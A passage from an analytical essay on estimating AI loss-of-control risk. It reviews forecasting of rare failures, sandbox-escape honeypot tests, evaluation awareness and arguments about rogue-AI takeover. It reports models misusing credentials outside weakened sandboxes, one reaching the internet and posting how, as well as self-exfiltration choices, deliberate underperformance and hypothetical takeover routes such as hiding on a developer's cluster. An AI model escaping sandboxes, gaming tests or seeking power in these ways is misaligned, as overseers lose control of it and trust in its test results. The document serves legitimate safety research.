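| 1,000 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 26% | Forecast |

No test query came close to reliably producing the behaviour, but the developer should expect a million users' queries to include one with about a 25% chance of producing it. The forecast is sensitive to the slope of the line. If each step multiplied −log *p* by three-quarters instead of two-thirds, that chance would be 14%.

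One of the experiments tested choices that resemble principal-agent failures. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before users arrive. Each prompt gave the model a particular personality and a role as an assistant in a field such as sales or medicine. The model then answered questions with two options, one of which involved what the researchers call power-seeking (gaining power), self-preservation (avoiding being taken offline) or self-exfiltration (moving its own weights or other important information elsewhere).

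Researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 system prompts to forecast how likely the model would be to choose the misaligned option under the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline that fits a log-normal curve to all the test results instead of concentrating on the highest.

The method was less accurate where a developer would need it most, in cases where no system prompt in the test had pushed the model past a 50% chance of choosing the misaligned option. The average error in these cases was 0.14, against 0.18 for the baseline. A developer whose model has passed this test wants to know whether some other prompt would make it fail, and an error of 14 percentage points could easily change the answer.

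Jones and colleagues also forecast what share of system prompts would push the model past 50%. Their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the baseline. The errors are large because slightly misjudging the most extreme cases greatly changes the estimate of how rare they are.

They did not forecast aggregate risk for these choices, since a developer can make the model always give its most likely answer. They did forecast it for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, and found that it could be high even when no single query was likely to elicit them. In related experiments on worst-query risk, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have fixed.

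These results come from multiple-choice questions, and an agent that picks the harmless option there might act differently after several hours of work with real tools. The researchers also drew the test queries and the simulated deployment queries from the same pool, but in real deployments the queries can change as users find new uses for a model and attackers adapt to it. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests. Jones and colleagues think the line can reasonably extend to billions of queries, but reaching that scale from 1,000 tests means extending a line fitted to ten points by a factor of a million.

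### Asking the same thing 10,000 times

Testers can also miss rare failures by trying each request only once. When Angell and colleagues took only the most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B also began at 1.6% but rose to 64%, a difference between the two models that testers could not have seen from one answer per request.

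Llama gave no harmful answers to 26% of the requests in 10,000 trials of each. This does not prove those requests safe, because the upper bound on each one's rate of harmful answers is still 300 in a million.

This experiment measures compliance with harmful requests, which is misuse, so it doesn't test whether an agent pursues goals of its own. A model that never helped a fraudster might still deceive its employer, and even frequent compliance wouldn't show that a model has its own goals. Still, if an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, a single run of each scenario provides little evidence about its rare behaviour.

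Running every test ten thousand times would take a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues developed a more efficient method based on importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They then sample answers from it and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. For example, if 50 of 500 answers are harmful and each was a thousand times less likely from the original, the estimate is 50/(500 × 1,000), or one in 10,000. The method needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as plain sampling to give roughly the same results.

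The method works only if the altered model misbehaves in the same ways as the original. It also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. Developers could try it on behaviour closer to disloyalty than to misuse, and the researchers applied it to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Researchers also found that rewording a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Better sampling can't solve this problem. An agent reads web pages, files and error messages as it works, so it rarely faces the exact situation that somebody tested.

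### Tempting the strongest models

The most capable current agents have more serious opportunities to misbehave than a small chatbot. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests whether its models take such opportunities. The models work inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. Anthropic weakens the sandbox and puts something useful for the task outside it.

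The bait might be a file, login details or a simulated internet service. The instructions may press the model to hurry or to search thoroughly, but they never tell it to leave the sandbox or allow it to use what is outside. A second, secure sandbox surrounds the weak one to protect real systems. According to a Chinese-language news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), the test covers 26 weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, and the models run without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products.

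Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. 杨 also reports how often models used something outside the sandbox without reasonable authorisation, which is a narrower category. Mythos 5 did so in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 in between 0.6% and 1.6%.

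The newer models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, so most of the improvement is in what they do once they find a way out. Anthropic isn't sure why the models improved but suspects that training on respecting boundaries helped.

These rates all measure how often a model misbehaves when tempted, and Anthropic warns against treating them as probabilities in real use. Converting them into such probabilities requires knowing how often an agent at work finds a weak sandbox with something useful just outside it. If that happens in one task in 10,000, and the agent misuses what it finds 1% of the time, there would be one misuse per million tasks on average, or 100 over 100 million tasks. How often such temptations arise depends on how carefully companies set up their systems, so it can't be measured by testing the model alone.

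A fall from 25.8% to 1.6% is about sixteenfold. If agents faced such temptations sixteen times as often, because more companies used them or gave them more access, the expected number of misuses would be about the same as before the fall.

Companies can also make unauthorised use less likely. Models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the system prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked permission. When Anthropic combined this prompt with a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on commands before they ran, unauthorised use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to 0% for the five other models. But if each model went through 1,700 scenarios once, the true rate for a model with no observed cases could still be about 0.18%, or nearly 1,800 per million scenarios. The true bound is probably higher, because the scenarios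 share only 26 sandboxes and are therefore not fully independent.

Failure rates also don't measure how much damage each failure does. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by a significant margin, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released, according to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the model's system card (the developer's published account of a model's abilities and risks). Mythos Preview acted badly less often than its predecessors, but it could do more harm when it did. During internal testing, an earlier version of the model found a way to the internet from a secured sandbox and posted details of how it had done so.

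A better test result doesn't always make a developer more confident. Mythos 5.1 misused the bait about half as often as Mythos 5, but in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

### A score for predicting failures

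Testing every dangerous situation is expensive, so researchers would like to predict failures from simpler measurements. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a score for this in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They reasoned that an AI system would need three things to escape control: a motive that people did not intend, the ability to do harm, and the ability to get past monitoring. They measured these with 29 sets of tasks, most of them existing benchmarks. They then multiplied the three results, so a system with no misaligned motive scores zero, however capable it is.

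The score was tested by running 13 leading models through 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful aim and got past a monitor based on GPT-4.1. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The score was worse at predicting which scenarios a particular model would fail. Across pairs of models and scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation.

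The higher figure is uncertain because it comes from only 13 models. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of about 0.54 to 0.95, and even that range assumes the models are independent, although four belong to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series.

A bigger difficulty is that the scenarios push models towards the harmful aim. In one, an agent analyses malicious software, and the system prompt tells it to save a copy of the dangerous code in a hidden folder before deleting the original. An agent that does so is following an instruction, so if a real company had written that prompt, this would be misuse. In another, the agent is short of memory and may shut down other programs to free some. This comes closer to a principal-agent failure, but the prompt also encourages the agent to compete for resources.

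Failures were common in these conditions. One of the Qwen models failed in 32% of cases. Its failure rate fell to 22% after extra training and the addition of a monitor with information about its particular weaknesses. The study shows that the score can rank models by how often they fail under strong pressure. This ranking is useful because the worst models may account for most of the chance of at least one failure. The ranking doesn't give the probability of a rare failure during ordinary work, and the researchers acknowledge that simulations can't replace real events.

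Huang and colleagues also found that the models they tested scored much higher for noticing oversight than for acting against it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.71 for awareness of their situation, 0.21 for sabotaging controls and 0.18 for deliberately underperforming on tests.

### When the agent recognises the test

All the calculations above assume that tests are a fair sample of the work an agent will do. This assumption fails if a model can tell tests from real work. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. By December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) had reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

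Suppose an agent suspects it is being tested in 96% of its tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Of 10,000 tests without a failure, only the 400 it did not suspect are informative, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.75%. If it suspected every test, no number of tests of the same kind would give a useful bound.

But a model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's published findings on this in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

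The criticism is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, or in which direction. The direction matters because tests understate the danger if a model behaves better when it suspects that an examiner is reading, and overstate it if the model behaves worse because it thinks nothing is real, as seems to have happened in the break-ins of 2026. The same model could be careful in an obvious test of its honesty and reckless in what it takes to be a hacking exercise, and averaging the two results would hide both problems.

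Anthropic's written guidance for Claude encourages it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model did so reliably, recognising tests would not make its results misleading. To check this, researchers have to compare how the model behaves when it believes a situation is real with how it behaves when it does not. If the model is good at spotting tests, they will have few cases where it believes the situation is real, though they can try to suppress the internal activity associated with recognising tests or change the evidence the model sees.

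An agent might also misbehave only when the stakes are real, even if it can't recognize tests. Christiano describes influence-seeking systems that behave well until they can gain more from a breakdown than from doing their jobs. No tester can safely offer an agent that opportunity. An agent could therefore behave in every test as it would in the same situation in real life, and still betray its principals once it had enough power to get away with it.

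Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes misalignment that is present everywhere from misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a severe form of the first kind has gone unnoticed, and claims that the expected harm from the second is low. The report lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

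Despite this objection, good test results are still some evidence about current models. A perfectly cautious deceiver would produce the same results as a loyal agent, but current models misuse bait in tests that they have reason to suspect, which a careful deceiver would not do. A hidden disposition would also have to stay hidden every time the model mistook a test for real work. Millions of observations make that harder, but much less so for a disposition that appears only when an agent has a great deal of power.

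Evidence from real use avoids part of the problem. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage and, while a model is in use, tracking the highest probability that any single prompt produces the failure, so that developers can see when it nears a dangerous level. This would work best for failures that arise in ordinary tasks. Records of past work can't show how often agents would seize something large if none has yet had the chance.

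### The evidence as a whole

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies to assess how much published experiments show about loss of control. The studies covered eight properties that could contribute to it, including strategic deception, self-preservation and self-replication. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered that property fully, and whether its results would carry over to real conditions.

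Their overall verdict, published in October 2026, was that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This is a grade for the evidence, which points towards the risk but has serious weaknesses. It is not a probability, so it doesn't mean "unlikely".

No study received the highest rating for how well its results apply to real conditions. Most of the seven assessments of strategic deception supported the claim that models are capable of it, but the experiments usually relied on prompts that pushed models to deceive. In the work on self-preservation, harmful action was sometimes the only way for the model to keep pursuing its goal, so the model might have been solving the problem it was given without caring about its own survival. The conclusions of the two studies of self-replication conflicted.

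The choice of studies may also have favoured alarming results, because Uuk and colleagues gave priority to influential papers, and experiments that find nothing attract less attention. They point out that even with this selection, no verdict was stronger than "weakly plausible".

However, the models in the review date from mid-2025 or earlier, and one verdict now looks wrong. The reviewers rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible", largely because models had failed a well-designed test of it. Models suspect so often that they are being evaluated that they clearly know something about their circumstances, although situational awareness is broader than the ability to recognise tests.

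The break-ins of 2026 are also more realistic than the reviewed experiments, because the models acted on real companies' systems. But nearly all the evidence for lasting hidden goals still comes from artificial settings.

Uuk and colleagues did not combine their eight verdicts into an estimate of the chance of losing control, because nobody has a validated account of how the properties work together. They also suspect that there is a limit to what better experiments can show. The most realistic test of whether an AI system would escape human control is to give it a real chance to escape, which responsible researchers will not do.

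## Whether one dangerous system is enough

If an AI system did escape, the damage would depend on what it went on to do and on who could stop it. The chance of at least one failure matters most if a single failure can be catastrophic, and people who worry about that chance often take this premise for granted. The premise is easier to test as a probability. Let *s* be the chance that an agent that has turned against its principals goes on to cause a catastrophe, despite everything that people and other AI systems do to stop it. If each of *n* agents turns with probability *p*, and their fates are independent, the chance of catastrophe is

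1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ

If each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance (*p*) of becoming dangerous, about ten will. The risk of catastrophe then depends on *s*, the chance that any one dangerous agent causes it. Catastrophe is practically certain if *s* is 1, but its probability is about 10% if *s* is 1% and about 1 in 100,000 if *s* is one in a million. Nobody has measured *s*, and much of the dispute over rogue AI is about how large it is.

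### Drawing from an urn

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) discusses whether Western countries, in practice the United States, should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. It leans against a merger, mainly because a single project would concentrate power, but describes the answer as very uncertain.

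In a comment, Aaron Scher gave an argument for merging that he thought the note had missed. He compared building an AGI to drawing from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems. Each project is a draw, and one bad draw could be ruinous, so fewer draws are safer. If each draw has a 5% chance of being bad and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one bad draw is 14% for three projects and 23% for five.

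Scher adds that rival projects race one another and cut corners on safety, which raises the risk per draw. If that risk rose from 5% to 8%, three projects would have a 22% chance of at least one bad draw. He makes a similar calculation for theft. A spy might have a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project, but if there were three projects and a 33% chance of theft from each, the chance of at least one theft would be 70%.

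The number of chances for something to go wrong may differ from the number of projects. In 2026 Anthropic alone went from Claude Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and each new model was another chance. A merged project that trained five generations of models might create as many chances as five projects that trained one each. Scher's proposal therefore depends on the merged project inspecting each system carefully and not building the next until it is confident of the result. But if all the risk comes from a training method that every project uses, the probability that at least one of five projects builds a dangerous system is 5%, the same as for a single project.

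The argument also depends on a dangerous system being able to do more harm than a safe one can prevent. Scher states this openly, and thinks that if one group tried to destroy humanity and an equally well-resourced group tried to protect it, the destroyers would win.

### One good project

Forethought's researchers replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that one good system might be enough to prevent disaster. The table shows how much this matters by giving the chance of disaster under three rules, again assuming that each system independently has a 5% chance of being bad.

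| Number of projects | Disaster if any system is misaligned | Disaster if most are misaligned | Disaster only if all are misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.1% | 0.00003% |

Adding projects raises the risk under Scher's rule and lowers it under the other two. The very low figures on the right depend heavily on the assumption that projects fail independently. If there is a 1% chance that every project's training method fails, the risk is at least 1%, however many projects there are.

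The odds can also change whether having more projects raises or lowers the risk. One of the researchers compared five projects, two of which had solved alignment, with a single project that had a 40% chance of solving it, and preferred the five. If each of five projects independently has a 60% chance of failing, the chance that all fail is only 8%, but the chance that most fail is 68%, higher than the 60% for a single project.

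A good project could help the others by sharing an alignment method, by producing strong experimental evidence that ordinary training leads to power-seeking, or by showing that careful development can be profitable. Scher estimated that, if these happened, they would have about a 75%, 30% and 20% chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk. He doubted that they would happen, because a company that shared its method would give competitors valuable secrets. The researcher replied that an aligned AI could also help check whether other systems were aligned.

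The two sides' views are closer than their slogans. The same researcher thought rescue was much more likely than ruin at AI's current ability and for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons that could end the world. He later said that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

### Attack and defence

Scher argues that destruction is easier than protection. People die easily and, unlike software, have no backups. An AI might gain control by threatening a few people and their families. Assassins have killed 8% of American presidents in office, and mass shooters often succeed.

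The assassinations show that it is hard to protect one person, but each time the vice-president took over and the government carried on. A system trying to take control of a country would have to defeat its government as well as its leader. Terrorism is also inconclusive evidence, since Scher guesses that the average attempted terrorist kills between 0.5 and 10 people, and he concedes that killing everyone with current technology would be pretty hard. These objections weaken his point about extortion less, because a few people do control some dangerous things.

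His other examples are engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some support to the pandemic example. It cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology, and says AI may increase that advantage. The report treats the wider balance between attack and defence as an open question, partly because a tool built for defence can also help an attacker.

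In computer security, the balance between attackers and defenders may depend on how much each side invests. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random. The defender has only a 1% chance of having fixed the one the attacker found. But once the defender has fixed all 100, the attacker has nothing left to exploit. AI could therefore favour attackers at first and defenders later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns about the period in between, when AI systems can attack critical infrastructure that nobody has yet secured.

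Giving defenders more AI helps more against some losses than others. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* uses a theoretical model to distinguish ordinary, reversible losses from irreversible systemic ones. In this model, AI that detects and responds to trouble can reduce the ordinary losses, but AI reduces the systemic losses only if defenders use it for prevention, for example to find and remove dangerous permissions in advance. The paper also recommends varied monitors over more copies of one, because copies miss the same problems.

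Defenders usually have to obey the law. A rogue system can break into servers and spend stolen money, but a company's defensive AI can't legally enter someone else's computer to stop it. The defenders' advantages are money, public trust and the cooperation of the police.

In another comment, Scher argues that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could compress a century of technological progress into five years. Aligned systems would then have to defend against every lethal technology that resulted. If there were ten such technologies and each defence had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all ten held would be 35%. The assumption of independence is again the weak point, since better air filtration, for instance, would protect against many different engineered germs. But an attacker needs only one method that works, so defences that are good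 on average are not enough.

### One system against everyone

The AI researcher David Krueger took part in an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The AI in the game went conspicuously rogue, so the players shut AI down internationally. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and find a way to expand its power.

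The exercise shows that a drastic response can still be too slow, but the players' own assumptions about what the hidden system could do determined the outcome. Krueger also points out that the players had switched off the other AIs that might have fought the hidden system.

Outside the game, he thinks some individual copy of a superintelligent AI is almost bound to go rogue unless people change course. Its user might tell it to, it might misread a command, or it might suddenly "snap". The first is misuse, but the other two are principal-agent failures. He complains that many people think it is pretty good if AI systems lie, cheat, steal or kill only about 1% of the time, and says he has never seen a satisfactory argument for this view.

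His complaint is fair if *s* is large, because a 1% rate then makes catastrophe practically certain in a large fleet. But we can't treat the rate at which systems lie in a test as the rate at which they would kill people.

Computing power could also make a single system dangerous. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio notes that a human brain uses about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 AI chips uses about a million. He thinks one rogue AI with that much computing power could do a lot of damage.

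A rogue AI could not easily be both as powerful as Bengio's system and as well hidden as the one in Krueger's exercise. A million-watt cluster has an owner who pays for its electricity and can switch it off, while a system hiding on a few computers has only a small fraction of the cluster's computing power. A rogue AI could avoid this problem by staying on its developer's cluster and appearing to do its normal work. A failure of monitoring inside a large AI company might therefore be more dangerous than an escape to the open internet.

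Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the safety report's finding that current systems could not cause a loss of control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, gaining access to real systems and resisting shutdown. The finding dates from February 2026, before the summer's break-ins. It implies that *s* was near zero for the models of early 2026, but it is little evidence about later models.

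### Copying the rogue's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano assumes that whatever a misaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-term future, people with aligned AI and similar resources could do about equally well. The name comes from a mathematical argument about board games in which an extra move can never hurt. The second player can't have a sure way to win such a game, because the first player could make an opening move and then use the same strategy.

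Suppose rogue systems control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. We can think of the people as 99 groups, each with the same resources as the rogues. If each group can copy whatever the rogues do, each should end up with about as much influence as the rogues, leaving the rogues with roughly 1% of the influence over the future.

If Christiano's assumption is right, one misaligned system is not enough. Humanity's loss would be proportional to the share of resources that misaligned systems hold. That share is an average across systems, weighted by resources, so the risk would depend largely on how likely the average system is to be misaligned rather than on whether at least one is.

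The strategy-stealing assumption applies only if people have solved alignment well enough for their AI to compete on their behalf. Christiano thought the assumption was roughly true, but listed many ways it could fail. A reader objected that an aligned AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, and can't copy a strategy too complicated for the user to approve. Christiano replied that the AI would serve what the user would want on reflection, such as gaining influence that the user could later control. He also worried that some people would hand their resources to misaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

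Keeping influence also doesn't guarantee survival. A rogue AI that doesn't need air or food can poison both, and people can't credibly threaten to do the same to it. Krueger says Christiano hopes that, in the worst case, aligned AI could store human minds on computers until the fighting was over, which Krueger thinks sounds dodgy. A war could leave humanity's AI with 99% of the world's resources and most humans dead. Strategy-stealing would have held in that case, but one rogue would still have caused a catastrophe.

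*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an aligned AI may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones. People might also have to give their own AI more freedom to act quickly, because a system that waits for human orders could lose to one that doesn't.

### One dominant system or many

Timing partly determines whether a rogue AI would face rivals. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider AGIs that plan and seek power, and ask whether one will disable all the others or several will survive. They call this the polarity problem.

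In their simplest model, the first AGI prepares an attack as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence. Let *A* be the time needed to attack, *D* the time needed to defend, and *L* the lag between the first system and the second. The first becomes dominant if

*A* < *L* + *D*

If an attack takes six days, a defence takes three and the lag is 60 days, the defence is ready after 63 days, long after the attack. If the attack takes 30 days and the lag is 15, the defence is ready after 18 days and both systems survive. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for modest uncertainty about each figure, the chance of a single dominant system is almost 100% in the first case and about 0.3% in the second.

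In the model, the attacker has an advantage even when attacking and defending take equally long, because the defender starts later. The speed at which AI improves does not affect the result if it is the same for both systems, because it delays the attack and the defence equally.

A system that can attack might still choose not to. It compares the value of winning (*W*), of failing (*F*) and of leaving its rival alone (*N*), and attacks if its chance of success exceeds (*N* − *F*)/(*W* − *F*). If *W* is 100, *F* is 0 and *N* is 60, it needs a chance above 60%. If *F* is 50 instead, it needs only a chance above 20%. A severe penalty for failed attacks raises the chance of success a system needs, and so serves the same purpose as the institutions that, in Armstrong's view, keep human agents honest.

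Having more rivals also discourages an attack. If the attacker has an independent 90% chance of beating each rival, it has a 66% chance of beating all four and a 59% chance of beating all five. If it attacks only when its chance of winning is at least 60%, it would attack four rivals but not five. It would be even more cautious if it did not know whether it was ahead, since a rival might strike first.

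This model shows a gap in the urn argument. If the first AGI always disabled the rest, five projects would be no riskier than one, because only the first AGI's alignment would matter and the chance that it was misaligned would still be 5%. The 23% figure applies only if a misaligned system can do ruinous damage even after an aligned one has been built first. Scher believes it can, and thinks an aligned system would not help much by arriving three months early. An aligned leader might also have time to disable its rivals but lack permission to do so, whereas a misaligned leader would act without permission.

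Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a world with many systems. They suppose that only 10% of AGIs are aligned. A single dominant system would then have a 10% chance of being aligned, whereas a large population would almost certainly include some aligned systems. Forethought's researchers similarly replied to Scher that they were more worried about a lone misaligned system than about one or several among powerful aligned ones.

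If 95% of AGIs are aligned, a single dominant system would have a 95% chance of being safe, while a large population would almost certainly include some misaligned systems that people would have to live with indefinitely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that many AGIs could be worse for humanity than one if they were constantly in conflict. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes how such conflict might begin. One of two misaligned systems might attack humans early to gain an advantage over the other, and a single defector could draw in systems that would have preferred peace.

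In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren Millidge (2026) expects many systems, because the gaps between competitors are narrow, hardware takes time to build and extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. In the model, a narrow gap means a short lag, but if an attack takes hours, a lag of a few weeks is still long enough for the leader to win.

### The ability to win

A computational physicist has argued on an online forum that AI doom requires a system that has the goal of killing or enslaving humanity and is also able to do it. He expects developers to succeed in building AI without that goal before anyone builds AI with that ability. In the meantime, he thinks a system with the goal but not the ability would attack and fail, which would serve as a warning.

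He gives several reasons why the ability to conquer the world should be rare. Eight billion humans already have general intelligence, and none of them can do it. All complex software has flaws, and an AI's flaws should be worst in tasks that nobody trained it for, such as conquest. Some problems can't be solved by thought alone, so a plan that relied on a new weapon would need experiments, which take time and might attract attention. A system that expected better ones to overtake it might also rebel too early and put everyone on guard.

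In one of his illustrations, each new AI has a one-in-a-million chance of being friendly and a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to take over the world, so nearly all of them are hostile but too weak to take over. After enough failed rebellions, governments either ban AI or force companies to make it safe. In another passage, he imagines 1,000 safe systems ready to stop each rogue system, all as powerful as the rogue.

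A reader went further, arguing that a single agent could take over the world only if it were better than the vast majority of other agents, human and AI, at strategy, persuasion, hacking, engineering and much else. No human comes close, because specialists outperform generalists, and the reader expected the same to be true of AIs.

A second reader answered that general-purpose models tend to improve at almost everything together, as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Companies will also train AI to run large organisations, which takes many of the skills needed for conquest. The Claude models that broke into real companies in 2026 were general-purpose, which supports this answer. A rogue wouldn't need to master every skill itself anyway, because it could run copies on different tasks, use specialised software or pay people. The specialists' advantage still protects against a rogue that is no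 better than the systems defending against it.

We can also rely only partly on warning shots. People responded to the failures of 2026, and OpenAI changed how it contains its models. But a warning helps only if people act on it before they build something stronger. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano points out that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that persuades them to adopt expensive safeguards.

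### Many agents of ordinary ability

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. Because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, he estimates that whoever trained the first AI with roughly human abilities could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That would be more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

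These copies could earn money and pay for more computers. If they set out to defeat humanity, they would need somewhere safe from shutdown. They might persuade or threaten people into renting property for them, or take over a company's servers while the company saw only normal work. From there they could develop weapons and recruit more human allies. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among many companies and governments with their own AI doesn't help if the AIs on every side cooperate against people.

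This argument depends mostly on the copies cooperating. Karnofsky assumes that they do, along with the motive, to show what would follow. Copies of one model don't always behave alike, as the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 showed. A few hundred million copies that each did something slightly different would be a much smaller threat than the same number acting together. Copies might also have to communicate to coordinate an attack, and monitors could detect that communication.

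Karnofsky's numbers make the phrase "one system" ambiguous, because a single rogue instance that could copy itself onto enough hardware would soon become a population whose members all began with the same aim. The obstacle is getting the hardware. Running several hundred million copies takes the resources of a leading developer, so the danger again seems greatest if the rogue instance can use its developer's own computers.

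### Three routes to catastrophe

These arguments describe different ways for delegation to end in catastrophe, and each makes a different quantity important.

| Route | How the damage arises | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| One system | A single rogue does irreparable harm before anyone can stop it | The chance of at least one failure, and the chance that a rogue succeeds |
| Many systems together | A common cause makes many systems fail at once | The chance of a joint failure, and how far society depends on those systems |
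| Accumulated losses | Many systems each cause a small loss, and the losses add up | The average loss per system, and the number of systems |

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive catastrophe is sudden and comes from a superintelligent system. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions reinforce one another and weaken society until some event triggers a collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) traces the idea of accumulative risk to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 described a future in which evolutionary development slowly erodes humanity's core values.

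The first half of Christiano's scenario, about measurable stand-ins, fits the accumulative route because human control weakens gradually rather than failing at a single moment. The second half, about influence-seeking systems, fits mainly the joint-failure route. Systems trained in similar ways are likely to share a tendency to seek influence, and a common opportunity makes them act on it at the same time.

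The company that runs off with the money is a single failure, but Christiano presents it as an early incident that people survive. He expects something closer to the familiar picture of one malicious system only if AI improves so fast that the same basic problems arise inside one laboratory before the technology has spread. His scenario therefore includes all three routes, though the single system plays only a small part when progress is slower.

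A slow route can still end in the use of force. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, said Christiano's wording misled readers into imagining a future without robot armies. If AI systems run the military, misaligned systems will control or create forces that people can't defeat. In Christiano's own example, generals give an order and find that nobody carries it out.

The accumulative route depends on the average harm per system because total harm is that average multiplied by the number of systems. Suppose a million agents each divert $2,000 a year to uses their principals would not want if they understood what was happening. The total is $2 billion a year, although no single agent comes near any threshold for grave damage. Removing the worst agent would save about $2,000 a year, whereas reducing the average by a tenth would save $200 million.

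Small yearly losses can also compound. If people lost 2% of their remaining influence over society each year, they would have half their current influence after about 34 years and 13% after a century. At 1% a year, losing half would take about 69 years. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harms of this kind get less attention than sudden ones because no single event clearly breaks a rule. Its examples are flattery, manipulation and the loss of privacy through everyday use.

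The relevant average is how much influence principals lose, which can move differently from their income. Principals could grow richer every year while losing control over how their money was used. Hanson's evidence that agents' rents are modest is more relevant to this route than to the other two, but it does not rule this one out, because Christiano thought ordinary rents would be enough if agents kept accumulating them.

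Accumulated losses can also make the other routes more dangerous. A city that can run its power grid by hand can recover when an automated controller fails. After 20 years of relying on the controller, the city may have nobody left who knows how to do this, and a failure that would once have caused a week of disruption could cause a catastrophe. The same system would then have a higher *s*, even if it were no more capable and no more likely to go rogue.

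## Estimates built from a chain of premises

Nobody has measured how often capable agents will turn against their principals, or how often one that does will cause a catastrophe. Forecasters can still break the path to catastrophe into steps, judge how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three steps, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

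The rule is exact. Errors come from bad judgements about the steps, or from catastrophes that happen without going through all of them.

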